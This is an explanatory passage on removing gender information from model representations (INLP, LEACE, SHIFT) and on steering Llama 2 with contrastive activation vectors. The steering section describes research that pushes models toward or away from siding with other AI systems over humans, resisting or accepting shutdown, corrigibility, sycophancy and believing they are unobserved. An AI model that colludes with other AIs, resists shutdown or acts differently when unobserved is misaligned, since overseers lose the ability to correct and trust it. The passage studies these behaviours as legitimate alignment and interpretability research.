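Removing the direction can therefore change the behaviour of a system built on the embeddings, even when clusters remain. The task probably favours hard debiasing, because it depends on the links between occupations and the words "he" and "she" that the method removes. The remaining similarities have much more opportunity to affect a program that sorts people by the other words in their biographies.

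## Removing gender from a classifier of occupations

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected short professional biographies from the web for *Bias in Bios* and labelled each with the person's gender (male or female) and one of 28 professions. In the task, a classifier predicts the profession from the text, and researchers check whether it is correct equally often for men and women in the same profession.

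The true positive rate for a profession is the share of its members whom the classifier assigns to it. The gap for a profession y is the rate for women minus the rate for men:

GAP_y = P(prediction is y | woman in y) − P(prediction is y | man in y)

If a classifier recognises 70% of female surgeons and 85% of male surgeons, the gap for surgeons is −0.15. A single score for all professions is the root mean square of the gaps:

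GAP_RMS = √[(1/28) Σ GAP_y²]

Squaring prevents a gap that favours women in one profession from cancelling one that favours men in another.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the gap correlates strongly with the share of women in a profession, so the classifier does relatively badly on women in professions where they are rare. Removing names and pronouns from the biographies helped only partly. With averaged word vectors as input, the correlation was still 0.71, compared with 0.896 for the full text in a later replication.

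### Iterative nullspace projection

The replication was part of *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), which removed gender from the vectors without changing the text. The paper introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the repeated probing described in the first section. Each round trains a linear classifier to predict gender, then removes the direction that classifier uses from every vector. The rounds continue until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the more common label.

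The null space of a classifier is the set of vectors whose inner product with its weights is 0. Each round moves every vector to the nearest point in that set, which makes the classifier useless. Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, so if the directions are u₁ to uₙ, the complete edit after n rounds is

v′ = v − (v · u₁)u₁ − (v · u₂)u₂ − … − (v · uₙ)uₙ

Ravfogel and colleagues apply this to a neural network that predicts professions. They edit the vectors that enter its last layer, then retrain only that layer. They train each gender classifier on people from a single profession, chosen at random in each round, because the gap is measured between men and women in the same profession. Otherwise gender might be unpredictable across the whole dataset but still predictable among nurses.

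### Learned directions and hand-picked pairs

Ravfogel and colleagues first tried INLP on GloVe word vectors, using tests from Gonen and Goldberg. They labelled words by their projection on the he–she direction and took the 7,500 most male words, the 7,500 most female words and 7,500 neutral ones. Before any edit, a linear classifier separated the male words from the female words with 100% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP, and to 80.7% when they instead removed the differences between the ten word pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues.

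Both edits removed ten directions, so the number removed doesn't explain the improvement. INLP had an advantage, because its directions came from the same labelling that the test used. But the result fits the earlier evidence that stereotypes spread well beyond the differences between words like "mother" and "father".

After 35 rounds, the linear classifier predicted gender no better than chance (49.3%), and grouping the most gendered words into two clusters no longer separated them by gender. A small neural network with one hidden layer could still recover gender with 85.0% accuracy. Another non-linear classifier, the type Gonen and Goldberg had used, did no better than chance on the same vectors, so it is poor evidence that the information is gone when one non-linear classifier fails to find it.

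The neighbours of occupation words also changed little. The correlation between an occupation's original bias and the share of its neighbours that had leaned the same way fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. Some of the remaining correlation may be harmless because, as Ravfogel and colleagues note, "chemist" will have neighbours that used to lean male as long as it is close to other words about science.

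### Results on the biographies

For the main experiment, they used 393,423 biographies, a quarter of them for testing, and represented each in three ways: as word counts, as a sum of FastText word vectors, and as BERT's final activation at the marker that opens every text. They ran 100 rounds of INLP on the word counts, 150 on the FastText sums and 300 on the BERT activations.

| Input | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Gap before | Gap after |
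|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 78.2 | 80.1 | 0.203 | 0.124 |
| FastText | 78.1 | 73.0 | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| BERT | 80.9 | 75.2 | 0.184 | 0.095 |

With BERT, the gap fell by almost half, and accuracy fell by 5.7 points. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.883 to 0.470. With FastText vectors, it fell from 0.896 to 0.425, even though INLP left names and pronouns in the text. Deleting those words instead left a correlation of 0.71.

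When the input is word counts, one can see which words the edit affected. The weights of "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her" changed most. Some of the other words with large changes had no obvious connection with gender, which Ravfogel and colleagues attributed to chance correlations in the data.

These results are better evidence of control than the word-vector tests, because they measure a classifier's decisions. They also show the limits of that control, since half of the gap remained and 300 rounds can remove as many as 300 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations.

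### When linear erasure is complete

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved the theorem mentioned in the first section, that linear classifiers cannot recover a concept if and only if the average vector is the same for each of the concept's values. A linear classifier recovers a concept if its average loss, the penalty for wrong predictions that training tries to minimise, is lower than is possible by ignoring the vector and always giving the same answer. The theorem covers all convex losses, which include the usual ones for training linear classifiers.

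The proof uses the fact that the average of w · x + b over all women equals the score of the women's average vector. If the loss is convex, spreading scores around their average can't reduce the expected loss. A linear classifier therefore can't do better on the real vectors than it would if every vector were replaced by the average of its group. If the group averages are equal, all these replacements are identical, so the classifier can't tell the groups apart. If the averages differ, a small weight along the difference between them always reduces the loss.

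This argument doesn't apply to non-linear classifiers, because their average score over a group isn't their score on the group's average vector. Suppose the women's vectors are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the men's are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so training a linear classifier yields weights of zero. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, and a small neural network can learn to compute it. Even for linear classifiers, the guarantee covers the loss, not accuracy. In this example, a straight line can still put three of the four points on the correct side.

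The theorem also allows a much smaller edit than INLP. Let d be the difference between the two group averages, m the average of all vectors, Σ the matrix that describes their scatter, and w = Σ⁻¹d. For a concept with two values, the LEACE formula then reduces to

x′ = x − [w · (x − m) / (w · d)] d

The vector w has the direction of the best linear probe, given by the standard formula in the first section, and d is the mean difference. LEACE uses the probe to measure how much of the concept a vector contains, then removes that amount by moving the vector along the mean difference. Of all linear edits that make the averages equal, LEACE changes the vectors least in mean squared distance.

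Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT's activations for the biographies. Afterwards, a linear classifier could no longer predict gender better than chance. The accuracy of the profession classifier fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the profession classifier on the edited activations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap went back up to 0.158.

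Most of the improvement in the gap disappeared after retraining, even though a linear classifier still couldn't predict gender across the dataset as a whole. This is probably because LEACE equalises the average representations of all men and all women, whereas the gap depends on men and women within each profession. Even within a profession, equal averages don't guarantee equal true positive rates. Male and female surgeons can have the same average score for "surgeon" while a smaller share of the women score high enough for the classifier to choose it.

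Making the averages equal can leave a new trace of the concept. *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (Johansson, 2024) describes a dataset in which the two groups have exactly the same average after the edit. Holding out one woman moves the average of the remaining women slightly away from her, so she is closer to the men's average than to the women's. A classifier that assigns each person to the nearest group average will therefore get every such held-out person wrong. When Johansson applied INLP to sentiment labels, accuracy on held-out examples also fell far below chance. He could often reconstruct the original labels perfectly by grouping dissimilar vectors, especially when the vectors had more dimensions than there were examples. The problem arises when one edits the same data used to find the directions, and using separate data to find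 them avoids it.

### What the number of directions means

Ravfogel and colleagues concluded from their experiments with INLP that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions, whereas LEACE removes a binary concept by removing a single direction. These findings are compatible because the number of rounds INLP needs depends on the coordinates as well as the concept.

Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove this with a two-variable example in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*. Let S and N be independent, normally distributed random variables with mean 0, and let the concept be whether S is positive, so that N is unrelated to the concept.

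If the vector is (S, N), the best linear probe points along the first coordinate. Removing that direction leaves only N, and the procedure stops after one round.

Now let the vector be (S + N, N). It contains the same information, since subtracting the second coordinate from the first recovers S. The best probe does this subtraction, so its direction is proportional to (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves the component along (1, 1), which is proportional to S + 2N. A new linear probe can still use this component to account for about 13% of the variance in the label. Removing the rest of S takes a second round, which deletes everything that is left, including N.

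One direction would have been enough in both cases. In the second case, the mean difference points along (1, 0), and LEACE turns the vector (S + N, N) into (N, N), which no longer contains S.

The effect can be much larger in more dimensions. In an eight-dimensional example where removing two directions was sufficient, the standard procedure stopped after two rounds in the original coordinates. When Jin and colleagues stretched the space in 200 different ways, the procedure took eight rounds every time and removed all eight dimensions. They argue that the number of rounds also depends on the choice of coordinates, the type of probe and the rule for stopping, so it can't be used to measure how widely a model spreads a concept. They don't claim that gender is one-dimensional in BERT.

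When Belrose and colleagues repeated the amnesic probing of parts of speech, with 18 categories, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions from BERT's activations and still left some of the information readable. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. The damage to BERT's word predictions was greatest at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. Some of the harm that earlier work attributed to the loss of grammatical information may therefore have come from the loss of other information.

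### When the gender direction includes the profession

A probe for gender may use any feature that helps predict gender, which in real data includes profession. Kumar, Tan and Sharma prove in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) that a probe can use such features even when it doesn't need them.

They assume the most favourable case for the method: some coordinates of the vector encode only gender, others encode only the profession, and the gender coordinates alone predict gender perfectly. Many linear probes can then separate men from women without error. Standard training methods tend towards the one with the widest margin, or the greatest distance between the boundary and the nearest examples. If the profession correlates with gender among those examples, giving the profession some weight moves them further from the boundary. The widest-margin probe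 therefore always uses the profession to some extent, although this doesn't make it more accurate.

In an example with invented numbers, the first coordinate represents profession, with positive values for nurses and negative values for professors, and the second represents gender, with positive values for women. A fair classifier uses only the first coordinate. Because most nurses in the data are women, the gender probe's direction is (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1).

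| Person | Original vector | Projection on the probe | Edited vector | Prediction after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (1, 2) | 2.2 | (−0.32, 0.24) | Professor |
| Male nurse | (1, −2) | −1.0 | (1.6, −1.2) | Nurse |

Before the edit, the classifier made the same prediction for both people, but afterwards its predictions differ by gender. The edit mixed the two coordinates, and Kumar and colleagues prove that later rounds of INLP cannot separate them again. Each further round also shortens the vectors, and enough rounds can reduce them to zero.

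To test this on real text, they trained classifiers on examples that all had the same value of a concept, so the classifiers could not have learned to use it. Removing the concept should not have affected them. One task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Whenever the task and the concept correlated, INLP eventually reduced the classifier to guessing. On two tasks with tweets, where the concepts were the writer's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%.

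Stopping INLP early is not a reliable fix. Kumar and colleagues used INLP to remove the concept of sentence length from a classifier of artificial sentences, and stopped when accuracy began to fall. In one case, changing only a sentence's length then shifted the classifier's predicted probabilities by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before INLP was applied.

These experiments keep the classifier fixed after the edit, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues retrain its last layer, which can adapt to mixed coordinates but cannot recover deleted information. They also train each gender probe within one profession. This addresses the cause of the problem, because profession cannot help predict gender among people who share it. This may be why 300 rounds lowered BERT's score on the biographies by only 5.7 points.

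Their experiment with tweets, where they varied the correlation, is closer to what Kumar and colleagues predict. They trained a classifier of sentiment and used INLP to remove the writer's dialect, which was either African American or Standard American English. When dialect and sentiment were unrelated, INLP lowered accuracy from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English, it lowered accuracy from 84% to 67%. Accuracy should fall somewhat in that case, because the classifier can no longer use dialect as a shortcut. But 67% is well below the 75% reached when there was no shortcut, so the edit probably removed some information about sentiment too.

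Kumar and colleagues recommend testing any removal method by applying it to a classifier that doesn't use the concept and seeing whether the classifier starts to use it. They found that adversarial training, which trains a network so that a probe for the concept fails, did not pass this test either.

### Erasure against non-linear classifiers

Researchers have since tried to remove a concept so thoroughly that no classifier can recover it. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) trains a series of small networks to transform the activation vectors. Each network minimises the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a statistic that is zero only when the vector and the concept are independent, meaning that no function of the vector, linear or otherwise, gives any information about the concept. The training objective also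 rewards keeping the rest of the information.

The researchers tried to predict gender from the edited vectors with several non-linear classifiers and reported the result of the most successful one. On the biographies, after the best earlier method was applied, accuracy was still 8 percentage points above chance with BERT's ordinary activations and 14 points above chance with a version of BERT trained further on professions. Obliviator brought accuracy close to chance in both cases.

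Removing gender this way considerably reduced the classifier's accuracy. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) reduces this loss by training an encoder that turns an activation x into a new vector z, and a decoder that rebuilds x from z and the gender label. Since the decoder receives the label separately, z can leave gender out without making the reconstruction worse. Training penalises reconstruction errors and any dependence between z and gender.

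With BERT, the new vectors still gave about 74% accuracy on professions when non-linear classifiers could predict gender with only about 56% accuracy, roughly chance. At the same level of erasure, Obliviator gave 61% accuracy on professions if it could use the profession labels and 56% if it could not. Unedited BERT activations gave 79–81% in the studies of LEACE and INLP, so the new vectors perhaps lose 5 to 7 points, although the set-ups differ.

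Simai and colleagues prove that their erasure is complete if the reconstruction is perfect and z is fully independent of gender. Training on a finite dataset doesn't guarantee either condition. The theory also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of gender, but a person's profession is correlated with their gender.

This limits what any method can achieve. Suppose half of the biographies are about women, and 10% of the women and 1% of the men are nurses. A classifier whose input is independent of gender must label the same share of men and women as nurses, and at least 4.5% of its answers will be wrong whatever that share is. A classifier that made no mistakes would recognise every nurse of either gender, so it would have no gap in true positive rates. However, its answers would still contain information about gender. Complete erasure and equal true positive rates are therefore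 different goals, and someone who wants to close the gap may not need to erase gender completely.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the model. Akbari and colleagues found that, when profession labels were available, they could remove gender almost completely from the activations of DeepSeek-LLM-7B, a much larger model than BERT, with only a mild loss of accuracy. They suggest that larger models keep gender and profession more separate, and that the loss comes largely from how the model represents the two, not from how they are related in the world. The nurse example shows that this can't be the whole explanation, but the difference between the models indicates that much of BERT's loss was avoidable.

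### Switching off features by hand

All these methods need gender labels and data in which gender and profession don't always coincide. If every nurse in the data is a woman and every professor is a man, a gender probe and a profession probe are trained on the same labels, and removing one concept removes the other.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used this situation to test SHIFT, a method in which a person decides what to remove. They trained a linear classifier on activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of biographies of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

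SHIFT has four steps:

1. **Find the features that matter.** Marks and colleagues had trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream and on the outputs of the components in each layer of the model. For each feature, they estimated how much the classifier's loss would change if the feature's value a were set to zero. The estimate is (0 − a) times the slope of the loss with respect to the feature, averaged over ten points between 0 and a. This gave 67 features with a substantial effect.
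2. **Inspect them.** For each feature, they looked at the texts that activated it most and at the words whose probability it affected most. The texts came from a general collection, not from the biographies. They judged 55 of the 67 features to be irrelevant to the profession, including some that promoted words associated with women.
3. **Switch off the irrelevant features** by setting their values to zero.
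4. **Retrain the classifier** on the original biased data with those features still off. This step is optional.

In the results below, the gender column gives the share of predictions that match the person's gender, counting "nurse" as female and "professor" as male. The ideal value is 50%. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession (%) | Gender (%) | Worst group (%) |
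|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features off | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features off, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The original classifier had mostly learned to predict gender. Switching off the 55 features removed nearly all of this dependence, and after retraining the classifier was about as accurate as one trained on balanced data. Retraining didn't bring the bias back, whereas it largely had after LEACE. Choosing the features by hand worked at least as well as taking the 55 with the strongest effect on gender predictions, a method that needs the labels SHIFT is meant to do without. SHIFT did not work with individual neurons, because hardly any had a meaning a person could recognise.

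It is less clear how much of this success required sparse autoencoders. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, repeats the experiment with subsets of the 55 features. Ten of them come from the autoencoder directly after the embedding layer, where the vectors don't yet contain context, so a feature can only respond to particular words. Switching off only these ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% for the worst group, compared with 84% and 58.5% when only the other 45 were switched off.

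Deleting the gendered words from the text worked about as well as SHIFT with retraining. The post describes a classifier trained on the biased data with pronouns and titles such as "Mr" removed. Using activations from the model's first layer, it reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% for the worst group. With activations from layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used, accuracy was only 86.5%. The post concludes that the task is too easy to show whether SHIFT is useful. The full task, with all 28 professions, would have been a harder test, because De-Arteaga and colleagues had found that much of the bias in it remained after such deletions.

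Later work has applied the search for features to larger models. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that finds the relevant features with a sparse linear classifier. The method needs fewer features and much less computing time than SHIFT, but a person still has to identify which features are related to gender.

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether one can remove stereotypes from Gemma-2-9B, a model more than a hundred times the size of Pythia-70M, without destroying its ability to recognise demographic groups. They chose which features to switch off either by their estimated effect on the model's output or by their correlation with the concept. Switching off the features chosen by effect reduced gender and race stereotypes about professions without stopping the model from identifying which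 group a name suggested. Choosing features by correlation worked better for stereotypes about education.

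## Steering Llama 2 with contrasting examples

The edits in the previous section changed the vectors that a classifier receives. A chatbot writes its answer one token at a time, so an edit to its behaviour has to change the activations while it writes. In 2023, several groups did this by adding a vector to the activations at one or more layers. The main method in this section, contrastive activation addition, shifted the average behaviour of Llama 2 as intended in most tests. Later studies measured the effect on each input separately and found that behaviour shifted in the wrong direction on about a third of inputs.

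### From word vectors to running models

The idea resembles subtracting one word embedding from another. In activation addition, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, applied the subtraction to activations. They ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and recorded the activations h₊ and h₋ at one layer. They then multiplied the difference by a coefficient c and added it at the same layer while the model processed another text:

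h′ = h + c(h₊ − h₋)

The method needs no training, and it worked best at the middle layers. However, the two examples in a single pair differ in more than the intended concept, as with "she" minus "he".

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used many labelled examples to make models more truthful. They trained a linear probe on each attention head, a part of a layer that brings in information from other tokens, to predict whether an answer was true. They then selected the heads with the most accurate probes and, as the model generated text, shifted the activations of those heads in the direction from the average for false answers to the average for true ones.

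In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues named the wider field and applied such methods to honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. A later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), divides the work into two steps. Representation reading finds a direction by giving the model contrasting inputs, and representation control uses that direction to change the output. These steps correspond to diagnosis and editing.

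### Pairs that differ in one letter

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used hundreds of pairs of prompts instead of one. They mainly studied the chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer.

Each training example is a question with two possible answers, labelled A and B. For instance, one question asks the model to consent to a change that would make it use more slang, and the answers are yes and no. The researchers made two copies of the question and appended the letter of one answer to each. The positive copy ends with the answer that shows the behaviour, and the negative copy ends with the other. They then averaged the differences between the activations at the letter:

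v = (1/n) Σ [a(qᵢ, positive letter) − a(qᵢ, negative letter)]

Here n is the number of questions, and a(qᵢ, …) is the activation at the chosen layer for question qᵢ and the given letter. The model processes text from left to right and the copies are identical up to the letter, so the letter is the first token at which their activations can differ. Topic, wording and length are the same within each pair, which keeps many unwanted differences out of the mean-difference vector.

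The activation at an answer letter seems to reflect the choice it stands for as well as the letter itself. When the researchers let the model continue after a letter, it typically went on to justify that answer, even if it would normally have disagreed.

The letter is also a source of error, because activations at "A" always differ from those at "B". If the positive answer is A in half the pairs and B in the other half, this difference should cancel in the average. As a check, the researchers plotted the activations along the two directions in which they varied most. In a good dataset, the points should separate by behaviour as well as by letter. This separation appeared about a third of the way through the layers.

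Besides the refusal of requests, they tested six behaviours:

- **AI coordination:** siding with other AI systems over humans.
- **Corrigibility:** accepting correction and changes to its goals.
- **Hallucination:** inventing facts or accepting a false premise.
- **Myopic reward:** preferring a small reward now to a larger one later.
- **Survival instinct:** despite the name, a high score means that the model accepts being shut down.
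- **Sycophancy:** agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy.

"Acceptance of shutdown" would be a clearer name for the behaviour called "survival instinct", because the system prompt meant to produce it tells the model that it is happy to be turned off, and adding the vector made the model consent to being unplugged. The training sets for the six behaviours had between 290 and 1,000 pairs, and each test set had 50 further questions.

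### Choosing the layer and the strength

To choose a layer, Panickssery and colleagues added and subtracted each behaviour's vector at every layer in turn. The effect was strongest around layer 13 of 32 in the smaller model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the larger one. They used the test questions for this, which may have slightly inflated the results, although the best layers were similar for all the behaviours.

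They scaled the vectors for all behaviours to the same length, multiplied them by a chosen strength, and added the result at every token after the user's prompt. Large multipliers made the text worse, according to both human readers and OpenAI's language model GPT-4, which they used as a judge. This limits how far the method can push a behaviour.

A vector from layer 13 also worked when applied at other layers, and it worked even better at some earlier ones. Its effect dropped steeply around layer 17, perhaps because the model had already used the relevant information by then. Vectors from the base model, which had not been trained for chat, also steered the chat model, especially between layers 10 and 15, so chat training seems to have left these directions largely intact.

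The vectors can also show where in an answer a behaviour appears. The researchers compared the myopic reward vector with the activation at each token in an answer about whether to have a small cake now or a larger one later. Activations for the words about having cake later pointed away from the vector, and those for "just a small one now" pointed towards it. The researchers illustrated this use with examples but did not measure its accuracy.

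### Multiple-choice answers and system prompts

The table shows the average probability the 13-billion-parameter model gave to the answer matching the behaviour. A system prompt is a standing instruction placed before the conversation, and the positive one told the model to show the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No edit | Vector added | Positive prompt only | Positive prompt, vector added |
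|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Myopic reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Acceptance of shutdown | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

For five of the six behaviours, adding the vector raised the score and subtracting it lowered it. Adding the vector had a larger effect than the positive prompt for four behaviours. Combining the two gave the highest score for five, so steering and prompting can complement each other. The researchers tried several prompts but could not test every possible one, so a better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

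Sycophancy is the exception, because both adding and subtracting its vector slightly lowered the score. In the smaller model, the score fell from 0.69 to 0.62 with the vector added and to 0.54 with it subtracted. For sycophancy, these figures do not support the paper's claim that the method consistently steers all the behaviours on multiple-choice questions.

### Open-ended answers and fine-tuning

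People rarely ask a chatbot to choose between A and B, so the researchers also asked open-ended questions. GPT-4 scored the answers from 0 to 10 for how strongly they showed the behaviour. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the model, changing its weights by training it further on the same multiple-choice questions with the positive answers as targets. The table gives average scores for the 7-billion-parameter model.

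| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No edit | Vector added | Fine-tuned only | Fine-tuned, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 | 3.66 | 3.42 |
| Corrigibility | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 | 6.49 | 7.28 |
| Hallucination | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 | 5.12 | 5.80 |
| Myopic reward | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 | 3.50 | 6.16 |
| Acceptance of shutdown | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 | 8.86 | 8.80 |
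| Sycophancy | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Adding the vector raised all six scores, so a direction found from single letters can affect whole paragraphs. When a user suggested eating only dessert at every meal, the model with the sycophancy vector added called it a great idea. With the vector subtracted, it explained why the diet would be unhealthy. Some changes in the table are small, however. The average sycophancy score reached only 1.26 out of 10.

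Fine-tuning alone had a larger effect than steering alone on four of the behaviours. It failed on sycophancy, where training on sycophantic answers lowered the open-ended score to zero. Training on accurate answers unexpectedly raised the hallucination score from 3.28 to 3.96, while subtracting the vector from the original model lowered it to 2.60.

Adding the vector to a fine-tuned model strengthened corrigibility, hallucination and myopic reward beyond the level reached by fine-tuning alone. Subtracting the vector from a model trained on the negative answers weakened the same three behaviours further. The researchers did not optimise the fine-tuning, so the comparison may understate what fine-tuning can do. Computing a vector took less than five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning took ten minutes on two.

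The two kinds of test sometimes give different results. In the smaller model, adding the myopic reward vector barely changed the multiple-choice score (from 0.75 to 0.73) but raised the open-ended score from 1.65 to 4.38. This matters because most later studies of reliability used multiple-choice questions, which are easier to score.

### Effects on other abilities

To look for off-target effects, Panickssery and colleagues used MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They took ten questions per subject, reduced each to two options, and recorded the average probability the model assigned to the correct answer. The larger model scored 0.63 without an edit, 0.62 to 0.65 when any one of the six vectors was added, and 0.57 to 0.61 when one was subtracted.

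The researchers describe the effect as insignificant, but the largest fall, from 0.63 to 0.57, removes almost half of the model's advantage over guessing, which would score 0.50 on a test with two options. That fall came from subtracting the hallucination vector, although one might expect that to make the model more accurate.

Subtracting the sycophancy vector also slightly raised the larger model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 0.60 to 0.62, while adding it lowered the score to 0.57. But Joschka Braun and colleagues report in *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (2024), a post on the Alignment Forum, that steering vectors tended to make models perform worse, often to a highly significant degree. They add that many studies either did not measure this effect or underestimated it.

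### Measuring the effect on each input

The results so far are averages, which can rise even if many individual answers move the wrong way. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, therefore measured the effect on each input. They tested the method on the smaller Llama 2 chat model and Alibaba's Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, using 40 datasets, most of them about an assistant's personality, opinions or attitude to risk.

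A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. Tan and colleagues measured how much the model favours the positive answer by the difference between two logits:

m = logit(positive answer) − logit(negative answer)

The value m is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the positive answer's probability to the negative answer's. At m = 0 the answers are equally likely, and at m = 1 the positive one is about 2.7 times as likely. Measuring m reveals changes too small to make the model switch answers.

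Tan and colleagues computed m at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope is the **steerability**. For example, if m rises steadily from −1 at the lowest multiplier to 2 at the highest, the slope is 3/3 = 1. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of the intended effect on that input, and they call such inputs anti-steerable.

Every dataset had a wide range of slopes, including negative ones. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. The most steerable datasets, such as one on accepting neutral changes to the model's goals, had a single cluster of slopes around a high value. Others, including the one on myopic reward, had two clusters, one of which was sometimes negative.

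The choice of layer does not explain the failures. Tan and colleagues searched again for the best layer on the worst datasets and found the same layer for almost all of them.

### The position of the answer

Much of the variation came from whether the positive answer was A or B. The vector often worked better with one letter than the other, and which letter worked better differed between datasets. This happened even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters in the training pairs, which should have kept the average from favouring either one. In datasets with "Yes" and "No" answers, the vectors generally worked better when "Yes" was the positive answer.

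The slope here depends on the letter, so the usual corrections for letter preference don't help. An ordinary preference for B adds the same amount to the logit of B at every multiplier, which moves the line up or down without changing its slope.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each unit of steering raises m by 1 through its effect on the behaviour, and also raises the logit of B relative to A by 1.5. Half of the inputs can then move the wrong way.

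| Positive answer | Effect through the behaviour | Effect through the letter | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| A | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the average steerability is 1, even though half of the inputs are anti-steerable. The slopes form two clusters, as in some of the real datasets. A researcher who saw only the average would think the behaviour vector worked and miss that its effect depends heavily on the layout of the question.

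The answer's letter and the choice between "Yes" and "No" explained much of the variation in some datasets and little in others. Tan and colleagues suggest that a model may not represent some of the behaviours linearly, or may represent what people consider one behaviour as several. There may be similar biases that nobody has tested for.

### Other prompts and other models

Tan and colleagues tested whether a steering vector still works when the instructions change. They added a sentence to the system prompt or the user's message that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. For example, when the behaviour was believing that humans are not watching, they told the model either "You believe you are not being watched by humans" or the opposite.

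Behaviours that were easy to steer under the original prompt tended to remain easy to steer under the new ones. The rank correlation between steerability in the two settings was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. A rank correlation can be high even if steering weakens for every behaviour, and steerability did fall on average, particularly for Qwen.

The vectors also transferred somewhat better between prompts under which the unedited model behaved similarly. The relationship was fairly weak, with a rank correlation between the difference in behaviour and the success of the transfer of −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. If the pattern holds, it is a drawback for correcting faults, because the aim is usually to make the model do something it does not normally do.

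The same behaviours tended to be steerable in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.769 under the original prompts. Tan and colleagues also found high correlations with Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-70b, and concluded that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. But *Steering off Course* (2025) tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, and found that their effectiveness varied substantially across models.

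### Agreement between the training pairs

If steerability depends on the dataset, it may be possible to predict whether a vector will work from the activations used to compute it. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025; longer version by Braun, February 2026), Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues tested this on 36 datasets of the same kind with the smaller Llama 2 chat model. For each behaviour, they computed a vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions.

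An input counted as anti-steerable if adding the vector with a multiplier of 1 lowered m. About a third of all inputs were anti-steerable, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

Their first predictor is **directional agreement**. Let Δᵢ be the difference between the positive and negative activations for pair i, and let s be the average of these differences, which is the steering vector. Directional agreement is the average cosine between each Δᵢ and s:

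agreement = (1/n) Σ (Δᵢ · s) / (‖Δᵢ‖ ‖s‖)

Two invented datasets, each with two pairs, show what it measures:

| | First difference | Second difference | Average s | Cosine of each difference with s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (3, 0) | 0.95 |
| Low agreement | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | (1, 0) | 0.32 |

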